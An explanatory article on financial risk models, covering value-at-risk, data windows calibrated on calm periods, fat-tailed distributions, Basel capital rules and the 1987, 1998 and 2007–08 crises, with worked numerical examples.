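# Financial risk models calibrated on calm periods and their failure in crises

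## How banks came to measure the risk of loss

A financial risk model is a statistical procedure for estimating how much money a bank, fund or company could lose on what it owns. Nearly all such models use records of past prices, and many of those records are short and come from calm years. In the crises of 1987, 1998 and 2007–08, firms lost far more than they had prepared for. Economists, traders and regulators have argued ever since about how much the models were at fault and whether better ones would have helped. The argument also matters to people outside finance who must estimate the chance of a disaster from records that contain few or none, such as those who study the dangers of AI.

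The best-known of these models produce a single number called value-at-risk (VaR). It is the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small chosen probability, such as 1%, over a chosen period, such as a day.

### Returns, volatility and borrowed money

A portfolio's return is the percentage change in its value over some period. If a $100 million portfolio falls to $99 million in a day, its return for that day is −1%. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Traders call one standard deviation a "sigma".

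If returns follow the normal, bell-shaped curve, about 68% of days fall within one sigma of the average, 95% within two and 99.7% within three. With a daily volatility of 1%, a loss of more than 3% should occur on about one trading day in 740, or once in three years. Losses that large are more frequent in real markets.

Correlation measures how closely two returns move together, on a scale from −1 (always opposite) to +1 (always in step). Suppose an investor splits the $100 million equally between two assets, each with a daily volatility of 1%. The portfolio's volatility is also 1% if the correlation is +1, but only 0.71% if it is zero, because a bad day for one asset often coincides with a good day for the other. Anyone who underestimates the correlation will therefore think the portfolio is safer than it is.

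A bank's capital is what would remain for its owners if it sold its assets at their stated value and repaid its debts. Leverage is the ratio of assets to capital. A bank with $100 million of assets and $5 million of capital has a leverage of 20, so a 5% fall in the value of its assets eliminates its capital, and depositors and other lenders bear any further loss. *History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) explains why governments regulate bank capital. Loans are hard to sell quickly, so a bank whose depositors all want their money at once must sell at ruinous prices. Deposit insurance dealt with such runs, but it also left depositors no reason to check whether their bank was sound, so regulators set minimum capital requirements.

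### Defining and calculating VaR

The formal definition is short. Let *R* be the portfolio's gain or loss over the chosen period and *p* a small probability. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014), in *Model Risk of Risk Models*, define *Q* as the value for which

Pr[*R* ≤ *Q*] = *p*,

and VaR as −*Q*, which turns the loss into a positive number. Statisticians call *Q* a quantile: the point that cuts off the worst fraction *p* of all outcomes. A "99% one-day VaR" has *p* = 1% and a period of one day.

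Theory gives little help in choosing the probability or the period. Linsmeier and Pearson (1996), in *Risk Measurement*, noted that J.P. Morgan used a probability of 5%, while Mobil Oil used 0.3% in its 1994 annual report. They wrote that a VaR figure is meaningless without its probability and period. They also advised managers never to tell their boss that a figure is the most the firm can lose, because the firm could lose everything.

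There are three usual ways to find *Q*. The quickest is a formula that rests on the normal curve. On that curve 1% of outcomes lie more than 2.326 sigmas below the average, and 5% lie more than 1.645 below it. Over a single day the average return is close enough to zero to ignore, so

99% VaR = 2.326 × volatility × value of the portfolio.

If daily returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero, a $100 million portfolio with a daily volatility of 1% has a one-day 99% value at risk of $2.33 million. With a volatility of 0.6% the figure is $1.40 million, and with 3% it is $6.98 million. The holdings are the same in all three cases. Only the volatility estimate differs, and the analyst gets it from whatever period of past data is available.

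To get a figure for several days, analysts usually multiply the one-day figure by the square root of the number of days. At 1% volatility, the ten-day figure is therefore 3.16 times $2.33 million, or $7.36 million. This shortcut assumes that each day's return is independent of the last, that volatility stays constant, and that the bank holds the same portfolio for all ten days. Linsmeier and Pearson thought the last assumption might be unreasonable over long periods.

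Historical simulation does not use the normal curve. The analyst calculates what today's holdings would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 500 trading days, using actual price changes, and ranks the results. Suppose the five largest losses are $4.1 million, $3.2 million, $2.9 million, $2.7 million and $2.5 million. Five days are 1% of 500, so the 99% VaR is about $2.5 million (some analysts would take the sixth-largest loss instead). If the period contained more extreme days than the normal curve allows, the ranking includes them unaltered, an advantage that the CFA Institute's *Evaluation of Value at Risk Models Using Historical Data* (1997) pointed out. The method assumes that the market will keep behaving as it did in that period, and it cannot simulate a day worse than the worst one in the data.

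The third way is random simulation, or Monte Carlo. The analyst picks a probability distribution for the relevant market prices and interest rates, has a computer draw perhaps 10,000 random days from it, revalues the portfolio for each day and takes the hundredth-largest loss. For the simple portfolio above, with normal draws and a volatility of 1%, the answer settles near $2.33 million, and the simulation is unnecessary. It is useful for portfolios full of options, which are contracts whose value can change out of proportion to the price of the underlying asset. But the simulated days add no information about the market to what the analyst already had, and the volatilities and correlations behind the draws usually come from the same historical record as before.

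### From the 4:15 report to an international rule

Most of this mathematics was old by the time banks adopted it. In 1952, Harry Markowitz and A. D. Roy each published a way to combine volatilities and correlations into a measure of portfolio risk. In 1980, the US Securities and Exchange Commission used past returns to set the capital that securities firms had to hold. The capital was meant to cover, with 95% confidence, the losses a firm might suffer during the 30 days needed to wind it up. Holton regards that rule as a rudimentary VaR measure.

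The amount of risk that one employee could take on grew in the 1970s and 1980s. Exchange rates floated, markets in options and swaps developed, and a single trader could raise or lower the whole firm's leverage many times a day by telephone. Each trading desk had its own risk measures, and nobody could add them together because sensitivities to the price of crude oil and to the yen, for example, are in different units. Senior managers wanted a single dollar figure for the firm's risk.

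*Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009) reports that by 1989 J.P. Morgan's chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, had called for a "4:15 Report" on how much the bank could lose "if tomorrow turns out to be a relatively bad day". That is roughly what a 95% or 99% VaR measures. According to Holton, the trading units e-mailed in their sensitivities to several hundred interest rates, exchange rates and other prices every day. Staff combined these with a table of volatilities and correlations, which they updated each quarter from historical data, and applied the formula for a normal distribution. From 1990 the result went into a report for the daily 4:15 pm treasury meeting in New York.

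Clients who saw the system at a research conference in 1993 asked to buy it. J.P. Morgan did not sell software, so Till Guldimann, one of the system's architects, proposed giving the method away. The bank released it in October 1994 as RiskMetrics, with a fifty-page technical document. MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001) records that the release also included free volatility and correlation data for roughly twenty markets. The timing helped, because a string of companies had announced large trading losses in 1993 and 1994, and in February 1995 a single trader in Singapore brought down Barings, a British bank founded in 1762. In a 1994 survey that Linsmeier and Pearson cite, 43% of derivatives dealers used some form of VaR and another 37% planned to by the end of 1995.

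Software built on the same method could still produce different risk estimates. Holton reports a 1997 test in which two researchers gave the same portfolios and the same table of volatilities and correlations to software vendors who had all implemented the RiskMetrics method. The vendors' results varied by about 1% for currency forwards and by 21% for interest rate swaps.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from the leading industrial countries, agreed minimum capital standards in 1988, but these covered mainly the risk that borrowers would not repay. In 1993 the Committee proposed a standard formula for losses from changes in market prices. Banks objected that it was cruder than the models they already ran, largely because it gave no credit for diversification. The Committee's *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks*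 (1996) let banks choose between a standard method and their own models.

A bank that chose its own model had to compute a 99% VaR every day for a ten-day price move, from at least one year of data. Its capital charge was then the higher of two amounts:

- the previous day's VaR;
- three times the average VaR of the preceding sixty business days.

Under rules that took full effect in January 1998, a bank had to hold capital equal to three times its recent average value at risk (VaR), or to its latest VaR if a sudden rise had made that larger. The multiplier could increase from three to four if the bank's losses exceeded its forecasts too often.

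Banks disliked the multiplier more than anything else in the package, and some argued that a firm with an accurate model should face a multiplier of one. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, answered that even a perfect ten-day 99% VaR would be too little capital, since a bank should expect to lose more than that about once every four years. Nobody could have checked an estimate at a stricter probability, such as 99.999%, because losses of that size are too rare, though it would have looked more scientific. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) gave further reasons for the multiplier: market returns have fatter tails than the normal curve, and volatilities and correlations "can change abruptly".

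Hendricks and Hirtle also warned that a short observation period could produce a very low measure of risk if it coincided with an unusually long stable spell. The one-year minimum was a compromise between that danger and the slower response of longer records to market changes. They wrote that its main purpose was to keep banks with similar holdings from reporting very different figures, and that it was not a judgement about which period gives the most accurate estimate.

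The example portfolio shows how much protection the multiplier provided. The figures are based on the normal formula and the assumption that VaR has been steady for sixty days.

| Daily volatility in the bank's data | One-day 99% VaR | Ten-day 99% VaR | Capital charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $1.40 million | $4.41 million | $13.2 million |
| 1% | $2.33 million | $7.36 million | $22.1 million |
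| 3% | $6.98 million | $22.1 million | $66.2 million |

The bank in the top row, which has a calm record, holds $13.2 million. If volatility then jumps from 0.6% to 3%, the bank has roughly an 8% chance of losing more than that in the next ten days, even if returns still follow the normal curve. Multiplying by three allows for volatility to triple, but here it has increased fivefold.

### Losses beyond the threshold

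VaR marks where the worst 1% of outcomes begins, but it does not measure how large the losses beyond that point are. In the ranked list of 500 days above, the largest loss was $4.1 million. Had it been $41 million, the VaR would still have been $2.5 million. Traders can exploit this by taking risks that VaR does not capture. A portfolio that earns a little on 199 days out of 200 and loses $50 million on the other has a 99% one-day VaR of zero or less, because the loss has a probability of only 0.5%, below the 1% threshold. Selling insurance against rare events produces roughly this pattern of returns.

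If returns follow a normal curve, it hardly matters that VaR leaves out the size of losses beyond its threshold. When the example portfolio loses more than $2.33 million, it loses $2.67 million on average, so a manager who believes in the curve can treat VaR as close to a worst case. This is badly wrong when the tails are fat. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, now publishes capital rules that instead use expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a threshold.

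### Timeline of the crises

- **October 1987.** Stock markets crashed around the world, and Haldane counts the month among the three worst in a record of British share returns that reaches back to the South Sea bubble of 1720. Banks took up VaR as a main tool of risk management in the years that followed.
- **August–September 1998.** Russia defaulted on its domestic debt in August, and in September the crisis brought down Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund with very high leverage. Its failure gave banks and regulators a strong push towards stress tests, which calculate losses in a chosen severe scenario.
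- **August 2007.** As the market for risky American mortgages broke down, several large funds that traded shares by computer model lost heavily within days. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing 25-sigma moves several days in a row.
- **2008.** The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, and by early 2009 world share prices had lost more than three-quarters of what they had gained since October 1998. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) conceded that the capital rules descended from the 1996 amendment had missed some key risks.

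## Choosing the period of past data

Before calculating VaR, an analyst must choose a data window, the period of past prices used to estimate volatility and the size of rare losses. The Basel rules set a minimum of one year, which leaves much of the choice open. Li, Lyu and Wang report in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) that researchers use windows ranging from 250 days for risk forecasts to ten years for choosing a portfolio.

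A shorter window of recent data reflects changes in volatility faster. If volatility doubled a month ago, an equally weighted estimate from the last 250 days has risen by about 12%, and one from the last ten years by about 1%. But a short window provides little evidence about large losses. Only two or three days out of 250 belong to the worst 1%, so a 99% VaR from historical simulation depends on those few days.

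A short window will also usually contain no very large loss. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, puts the frequency of financial crises at one in 43 years. If the chance is the same every year, a one-year window has a 98% chance of containing no crisis, and a ten-year window has a 79% chance. A longer window includes more crises, but also market conditions that no longer exist.

Li and colleagues measured the trade-off on artificial data, for which they knew the true VaR. In one experiment they drew 2,000 daily losses from a normal distribution and raised its average by two standard deviations at the halfway point. From day 501, they estimated the 95% VaR each day.

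| Window | Variance of the estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 250 days | 0.0047 | 0.0282 |
| 500 days | 0.0025 | 0.0501 |
| 750 days | 0.0018 | 0.0710 |
| All past data | 0.0013 | 0.1254 |

The estimate from the full record was the steadiest but also the least accurate. The experiment makes short windows look better than they would in practice, because the average daily return in a real market never jumps as far as it did in the experiment. In a more realistic run, the behaviour of volatility changed instead, and the fixed windows became accurate only after most of the old observations had dropped out.

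One remedy is to vary the length of the window. Each day, a program compares the estimate from a long window with those from shorter ones, and keeps the longest window whose fit to recent days is not clearly worse than that of the shorter ones. On the S&P 500 share index from 2005 to October 2025, this method responded faster to the 2008 crisis and the pandemic than fixed windows did, though it still responds only after losses have begun.

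### Weights that fade with age

The RiskMetrics method has no sharp cut-off. The analyst updates the variance, which is the square of volatility, once a day:

today's variance = 0.94 × yesterday's variance + 0.06 × (today's return)²

With a decay factor of 0.94, today's return gets 6% of the weight and yesterday's 5.6%, and a return's weight halves about every 11 trading days. MSCI calculates that 99.9% of the information comes from the last 112 days, however long the record is. The developers chose the factor by comparing each day's variance estimate with the squared return that followed. The best value ranged from 0.9 to 1 across markets, and 0.94 worked well on average for one-day forecasts. For one-month forecasts they preferred 0.97, which lengthens the 112 days to 227.

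Suppose the $100 million portfolio from the previous section has had a volatility of 0.6% and then loses 3% in a day. The formula raises the volatility estimate to 0.94% and the one-day 99% VaR from $1.40 million to $2.18 million. With 250 equally weighted days, VaR would rise only to $1.46 million. If the market then goes quiet, the fading weights remove nearly all of the increase within ten weeks. The equally weighted estimate stays slightly raised for a year, then drops overnight when the bad day leaves the window, even though nothing has happened in the market.

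Fading weights therefore give a good estimate of current volatility, but six months after a crisis, that estimate contains almost no evidence of it.

### The calm decade before 2007

In his 2009 speech on stress tests, Haldane compared British data for 1998–2007 with much longer records. Most of the economic series start in 1857, and those for shares and government bonds start around 1700. The standard deviation of GDP growth was about 4 times as large over the long record as in the calm decade. The ratio was 5 for unemployment, 7 for inflation and 12 for earnings growth.

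These differences affected what banks prepared for. Britain's Financial Services Authority required them to simulate a recession of the severity expected once in 25 years. The worst fall in GDP in the 25 years before 2007 was 1.4%, but the average 1-in-25-year fall over the whole record was 3.8%.

For shares, by contrast, Haldane's table gives a monthly volatility of 4.1% for both the calm decade and the three-century record, so the normal formula would have produced the same VaR from either. But the long record had much fatter tails. Kurtosis, which rises with the frequency and size of extreme values and is zero for the normal curve on the scale he used, was 3.8 in the decade and 62.3 over the long record, about 16 times as high. Some of the difference comes from enormous gains, since the long record is skewed towards large rises. For bond yields the ratio was 10. Haldane also quotes a ratio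 of 6 for house prices, but his table gives −0.4 for the decade and 2.0 for the longer period, and a ratio means little when one of the numbers is negative.

Haldane then measured the three worst months in the share record against the calm decade alone. September 1720, October 1720 and October 1987 would have been 12.7-, 6.9- and 6.5-sigma events, which should practically never happen under a normal distribution. Because volatility was the same in both periods, these months are just as many sigmas from the average when measured against the long record, but someone using the long record would know that such months occur.

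Haldane also estimated what this mistake would cost sellers of put options, which pay their owner if a share price falls below a set level and so act as insurance against a crash. If the long record was the better guide, a seller who priced puts on British shares in mid-2007 from the calm decade would have charged about 45% too little for cover starting at the current price, and nearly 90% too little for cover starting 50% lower. He worked through the example of a five-year put sold in June 2007 that paid out once shares had fallen 40%. By February 2009, hedging it would have cost the seller roughly 60 times the premium. He attributed about half of that loss to the misjudged distribution.

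All these comparisons use the long record as the true measure of risk, which is open to dispute. Few companies had listed shares in 1720, and Britain's GDP record includes two world wars. An analyst in 2006 could have argued in good faith that the economy had changed and the old data no longer applied.

### When old data help a forecast

Econometricians call a lasting change of this kind a structural break. Discarding all the data from before the break can make a forecast worse, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. The earlier data always add bias, because they come from a different regime, but they can also reduce random error by enlarging the sample. Which effect is larger depends on the case.

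Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the average of some quantity with standard deviation σ, and 50 days have passed since the break. An estimate from those 50 days alone has an error variance of σ²/50, or 0.02σ². Adding 200 older days cuts this to 0.004σ² but pulls the estimate four-fifths of the way towards the old average. If the average shifted by *d*, that adds a squared bias of 0.64*d*². The older days improve the estimate if *d* is less than about 0.16σ.

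Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting*, derived a general threshold for discarding data from before a break. If the forecaster knows the date of the break, discarding the old data improves the forecast once the shift exceeds one standard deviation of the forecast distribution. In this example, that is the same 0.16σ. The threshold can rise to three standard deviations if the forecaster has to estimate the date. In a large set of macroeconomic and financial series, they found that breaks big enough to matter for forecasting were two to three times rarer than a standard test indicated.

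These results concern forecasts of an average, but a one-day VaR depends almost entirely on the spread of outcomes. Pesaran and Timmermann consider a case in which the average has stayed the same and volatility has risen. The forecaster should then use the whole record to estimate the average, but only the data since the break to estimate volatility. A risk manager who includes calm years in a volatility estimate after such a break will understate the risk.

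The argument for a short window is weaker for rare losses, because the window may contain none. Chiriac and Pohlmeier (2010), in *How Risky is the Value at Risk?*, tested this on three indices, each built from 30 American stocks. They estimated one-day 99% VaR from data starting in 1987, 1996, 2001 or 2005 and counted the exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeded the forecast. In the calm first half of 2007, two years of data were enough. From July 2007 to July 2009, the benefit of a longer record depended on the model. The share of days with an exception, which should have been 1%, was as follows for two of the indices.

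| Model and index | Data from 1987 | Data from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve, small companies | 2.94% | 2.94% |
| Fat-tailed model, small companies | 0.39% | 2.74% |
| Normal curve, large companies | 3.72% | 4.51% |
| Fat-tailed model, large companies | 0.98% | 1.17% |

Using twenty years of data, including the 1987 crash, did not improve the normal model for small companies, because a normal distribution cannot represent frequent extreme losses. The fat-tailed model can, and the longer window improved it greatly for small companies but only slightly for large ones. Across the 120 forecasts that Chiriac and Pohlmeier compared, the assumed distribution had a statistically significant effect, but the length of the window on its own did not.

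An analyst can also use two windows at once, a short one for current volatility and a long one for the shape of the tail. *A generic nonparametric value-at-risk estimator for high dimensions* (2026) describes a version that divides each past return by the volatility at the time, then rescales it to current volatility. With volatility estimated from the latest 14 days, losses exceeded the 99% VaR about 1% of the time whether the older returns covered five years, ten years or all available history. This removes much of the conflict between short and long windows, but it does not help just before a crisis, when volatility may not have risen in the latest 14 days.

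### Long calm as a warning

Data from a calm period may contain too little information about crises, and there is also evidence that long calm makes a crisis more likely. The economist Hyman Minsky, who used the phrase "stability is destabilizing", argued in the 1970s that people who see little risk borrow and lend more, until the financial system becomes fragile.

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested the idea on share prices from 60 countries, with data for two of them going back to 1800. The sample covered 3,700 country-years and 259 banking crises. For each country, they calculated annual volatility from inflation-adjusted monthly returns and estimated its slow-moving trend using only data available at the time. They then examined whether volatility above or below the trend predicted the start of a banking crisis, controlling for income, inflation,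 public debt and the quality of political institutions.

With these other factors included, the level of volatility did not predict crises, but a long spell of volatility below its trend did. The effect was largest with an average over the previous five years, when volatility 1% below trend went with a 1.01% higher probability of a crisis. The figure was 0.64% with a one-year average and 0.84% with a ten-year average. These are marginal effects, which economists normally read as percentage points. For comparison, a typical OECD country has had a banking crisis about once every 37 years, or a 2.7% chance per year.

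Danielsson and colleagues tested low volatility as a warning of crises, using a score that is 50% for a coin toss and 100% for perfect prediction. Low volatility alone scored 76%. On data from an earlier study of credit booms, it scored 80% alone and 85% when combined with credit growth. They also found that, in more recent data, lending and the leverage of financial firms both rose above their trends after long calm, which is evidence for Minsky's mechanism.

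A VaR limit can allow a trading desk to hold larger positions in calm periods. With a limit of $2.33 million, a desk can hold $100 million of the example portfolio when volatility is 1%, and $167 million when it is 0.6%. If volatility then rises to 3%, the VaR of the larger position is $11.6 million, five times the limit.

The study found no significant link between either high or low volatility and banking crises from 1800 to 1913, which it attributes to the small role of stock markets and the fact that most banks were partnerships. It also found no link in a sample of 24 OECD countries from 1967 to 2006. Crises also cluster, so the 259 crises amount to far fewer independent cases. After grouping them into 48 episodes, the study still found that volatility in the preceding five years was significantly below trend on average. The evidence is good enough to reject treating five calm years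 as proof of safety, but it doesn't show how much to add to a VaR estimate.

### Signs that a window is misleading

One warning sign a bank can find in its own figures is a VaR that falls while positions grow. Suppose the example portfolio grows from $100 million to $150 million while its VaR drops from $2.33 million to $2.09 million. The whole decline comes from the volatility estimate, which has fallen from 1% to 0.6%. At the old volatility, the VaR would be $3.49 million. Managers can detect this by recalculating VaR each month with volatility held at an earlier or long-run level, and asking whether they would still accept the position. According to Haldane, banks' balance sheets more than tripled between October 1998 and June 2007.

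Another warning sign is that the result changes greatly when the analyst adds one crisis year. Four years at a volatility of 0.6% give the example portfolio a VaR of $1.40 million. Adding a fifth year at 3% raises it to $3.36 million, with no change in the holdings. Haldane tested this with real data by estimating the loss that shareholders in major British banks should exceed 10% of the time. When he added the crisis to share prices up to July 2007, the estimate rose by almost 60% on average and more than doubled for some banks. An analyst who had made the same comparison in 2006, using an earlier crisis, would have seen how much the lower estimate depended on the dates chosen. Bank capital rules now require a calculation based on a period of stress for much the same reason.

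This check requires a crisis year that can be added to the data. Chiriac and Pohlmeier noted that data are scarcest for new financial products. If a product has traded only in good years, no window of its price data includes a crisis, so the analyst has to allow for one by other means.

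## Choosing the shape of the tail, and what a 25-sigma loss means

In August 2007, David Viniar of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". One of the bank's hedge funds, Global Equity Opportunities, had by then lost 27% of its value since the start of the year, as many funds with similar positions sold at once. According to Euromoney's *Monday August 13*, Goldman announced on 13 August that it and outside investors would put $3 billion into the fund.

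Hardly any data window contains a 25-sigma loss, so to estimate how often one should occur, an analyst has to choose a shape for the tail, which is a formula that extends the pattern of recorded losses to larger ones. The usual choice was the normal curve. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how long a trader would have to wait for large losses if losses followed that curve. With 250 trading days in a year, a loss of at least 5 sigma should occur once in 13,932 years, one of at least 7 sigma once in 3.1 billion years, and one of at least 25 sigma once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. The chance of a 25-sigma loss on any given day is comparable to that of winning the British lottery 21 or 22 times in a row.

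In the crash of 19 October 1987, the price of futures on the S&P 500 share index fell 29%. Jackwerth and Rubinstein (1996), in *Recovering Probability Distributions from Option Prices*, calculated the probability of this fall by assuming that the logarithm of the price follows a normal curve with a volatility of 20% a year, or about 1.26% a day. Webb (2012), in *Trading and Fat Tails*, reports their result as a 27-sigma move with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

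### Bad luck or a bad model

Dowd and colleagues asked whether Goldman had been incredibly unlucky or just incompetent. A tiny probability cannot settle this alone. Any exact sequence of a thousand coin tosses is also astronomically improbable, and nobody concludes from it that the coin is unfair. What counts is how much more probable the loss would have been under some other model. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

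odds on the normal curve after the loss = odds before × Pr[loss if normal] ÷ Pr[loss if the rival model is right]

Suppose a risk manager starts out believing that the normal curve is a million times more likely to be right than a rival model in which a 25-sigma day comes about once in 300 years. The probability of such a loss on any given day is 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸ under the normal curve and 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ under the rival. After a single 25-sigma day, the odds that the normal curve was right and the loss was extreme bad luck, as Viniar's figure implies, fall to about 2 × 10⁻¹²⁷ to 1. The choice of rival hardly matters. If such a day came only once in a trillion years under the rival, the odds would still be about 10⁻¹¹⁷ to 1.

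The manager would learn much less from a 3-sigma day. Such a day is about five times as likely under the rival as under the normal curve, so the odds would fall from a million to one to about 200,000 to one.

Bayes' rule shows that something in the calculation was wrong, but not which part. For example, if the fund's true volatility was five times the bank's estimate, a loss reported as 25-sigma was really a 5-sigma loss.

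Evidence against the normal curve had existed for decades. Finger (2008), in *Doomed to repeat it?*, compared each daily return of the Dow Jones Industrial Average since 1900 with the volatility that a RiskMetrics model would have forecast the day before. By the end of July 1914 the index had suffered five losses of about 6 sigma or more, when under the normal curve one such loss would be expected in four million years.

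A crude repair is to keep the normal curve and widen it. *When the uncertainty about the model is higher than the uncertainty in the model*, an essay on the website LessWrong, points out that multiplying sigma by seven would turn the 1987 crash from a 20-sigma event into roughly a 3-sigma one. For the example portfolio, which has a daily volatility of 1%, this would raise the 99% VaR from $2.33 million to $16.3 million. But the model would then predict a loss of more than 7% on one day in six, which badly overstates the risk on ordinary days.

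### Curves with fatter tails

Webb credits the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot with observing in 1963 that changes in many speculative prices have a higher peak and fatter tails than the normal curve. Mandelbrot proposed modelling them with the stable Paretian family of distributions, in which every member except the normal curve has infinite variance. The economist Eugene Fama took up the idea and concluded that share returns did seem to come from that family, according to *October's Market Demons* (Chandrashekaran, 1998). If that is right, volatility calculated from past data never converges to a fixed value as more data are added, and measuring losses in sigmas makes little sense.

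Student's t distribution is a less drastic alternative. It is bell-shaped, and its tails get fatter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom falls. The variance is finite whenever this parameter is above two. With three degrees of freedom, rescaled so that the standard deviation is 1, the probability of a loss larger than *k* sigma is close to 0.21/*k*³ when *k* is large. At *k* = 25 that is about one day in 74,000, or once in 295 years of trading.

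| Loss of at least | Normal curve | Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 3 years | 8 months | 7 months |
| 5 sigma | 13,932 years | 6 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 sigma | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 160 years | 19 years |
| 25 sigma | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 15,000 years | 295 years |

Dowd and colleagues dismissed this defence in a footnote. They granted that fat tails raise the probability of a 25-sigma day, but thought that moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. With three degrees of freedom it moves by more than 130 places, and a 25-sigma loss comes once in 295 years, which a bank could reasonably prepare for. However, fat tails do not explain several such days in a row. If daily losses are independent, even this distribution produces 25-sigma losses on two consecutive days only once in about 22 million years.

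The number of degrees of freedom is hard to determine. Chandrashekaran used the average and volatility of daily S&P 500 returns over two decades to calculate the chance that the worst day in a century would be at least as bad as the index's 20.5% fall in October 1987. The chance was 1.5% with five degrees of freedom, 9% with four and 43% with three. Formal tests rejected both the lognormal curve and the version with five degrees of freedom. The version with three passed one test but failed another at the 5% level.

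Much of the evidence against five degrees of freedom came from the crash of 19 October 1987. Excess kurtosis, a measure of extreme values, was 80 in the full data but 7.5 without that day. A t distribution with five degrees of freedom has an excess kurtosis of 6, so an analyst whose data excluded the crash would have had good reason to choose it.

A 99% VaR would not have revealed the problem either. The worst 1% of days in the S&P data began at a loss of 2.29%. That threshold was 2.17% under the lognormal curve, and 2.44% and 2.45% under the two t distributions. The lognormal estimate was the closest of the three, even though the crash was practically impossible under that curve.

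S&P 500 option prices after the 1987 crash implied much fatter tails than the lognormal curve. Jackwerth and Rubinstein calculated that the implied probability of a fall of about 36% in a year, or 3 sigma, was about 10 times the lognormal probability, and that of a fall of about 46%, or 4 sigma, about 100 times. These "risk-neutral" probabilities also reflect the extra that investors will pay for protection, so they probably overstate how often traders expected a crash.

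### Volatility that changes from day to day

Returns can have fat tails overall even if they follow a normal curve on each day. Suppose daily volatility is 0.6% on nine days out of ten and 3% on the tenth. Volatility over the whole record is then 1.1%, so a 5-sigma loss is about 5.5%. That is less than two sigmas by the volatility of a turbulent day, and a loss at least that large occurs about once in 300 trading days. Under a single normal curve with the same overall volatility, it would occur about once in 3.5 million days.

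GARCH models, short for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, turn this idea into a daily forecast:

next day's variance = ω + α × (today's return)² + β × today's variance

The analyst estimates ω, α and β from past returns. The RiskMetrics rule is the special case with ω = 0, α = 0.06 and β = 0.94. In an ordinary GARCH model, ω is positive and α and β add up to less than one. The volatility forecast rises after a large move in either direction and stays high for a while, as real volatility does, then drifts back to a long-run average.

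Chandrashekaran fitted such a model to S&P returns from March 1980 to September 1987 and ran it through the crash. Its volatility forecast rose from 1.06% on 13 October to 1.55% on 19 October because the market had already fallen sharply. The crash was a 13-sigma event measured against that forecast, compared with about 20 sigma measured against the two-decade average volatility. Even a 13-sigma loss is practically impossible under a normal distribution, so a model of this kind needs a fat-tailed distribution for the part of each return that the volatility forecast does not explain.

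Finger tested that combination on about 30,000 days of the Dow, using a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, and found 32 losses of 5 sigma or more. The t distribution predicts about 20, so large losses were more frequent than it predicts, but it still fits far better than the normal curve, which predicts none. Finger expected between 29 and 49 such losses and concluded that the model fitted well, but his range matches a count of gains and losses together.

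### The same fall can be 4 sigma or 13

The number of sigmas in a loss depends as much on the volatility forecast as on the loss. These are four of the largest surprises Finger lists for the Dow, with his forecasts from just before each one.

| Date | Fall in the index | Forecast volatility, per year | Size in sigmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 1929 | 12.8% | 34.2% | 6.4 |
| 26 September 1955 | 6.5% | 8.1% | 13.3 |
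| 19 October 1987 | 22.6% | 32.4% | 12.6 |
| 27 February 2007 | 3.3% | 6.8% | 7.8 |

The largest surprise in 108 years was the market's reaction to President Eisenhower's heart attack, which came during a very quiet period. The fall of 29 September 2008, when Congress rejected the first bank rescue plan, was one of the twenty largest in the index's history but was only a 3.7-sigma event, because the volatility forecast was already high. In 1987 the forecast also rose within days. By Chandrashekaran's figures, a 5.2% fall on the Friday before the crash was a 4.2-sigma event, while an 8.3% fall on the Monday after it was only a 2-sigma event.

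This makes "several days in a row" the oddest part of Viniar's statement. Under the RiskMetrics rule, one 25-sigma loss multiplies the next day's volatility forecast by 6.2. A second loss of the same dollar amount would be a 4-sigma event, and a third would be below 3. Even if volatility were estimated from 250 equally weighted days, the second loss would be about 13 sigma. Unless the losses grew enormously from one day to the next, or came from a different position each time, Goldman was measuring them against a sigma it had not updated.

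It is also unclear what had moved by 25 sigma. Salmon, in *One Question for David Viniar*, asked for a single price that had moved that far, since markets that month were volatile but not extraordinarily so. It may have been the return on a trading strategy. A fund that buys some shares and sells others short can have very low volatility in calm years. If its daily sigma is 0.2%, a 5% loss in one day is a 25-sigma event, even if no share index moves much.

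### Fitting only the largest losses

Extreme value theory leaves out ordinary days altogether. In its most common form, called peaks over a threshold, the analyst picks a high threshold *u* and studies how far losses go beyond it. Mathematicians proved in the 1970s that, for nearly all the distributions in common use, these excesses come closer and closer to a single family of curves as the threshold rises. This is the generalized Pareto distribution. For an excess of *y*,

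Pr[loss > *u* + *y*, given that loss > *u*] = (1 + ξ*y*/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ, the shape parameter, sets how quickly the tail thins out. The normal curve corresponds to ξ = 0, where the formula becomes an exponential decline. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss. A positive ξ means a fat tail, and the t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a ξ of one-third. The variance is infinite once ξ reaches one-half, and the average loss is also infinite once ξ reaches 1. Multiplying the formula by the share of days with losses above *u* gives the probability of a very large loss on any given day.

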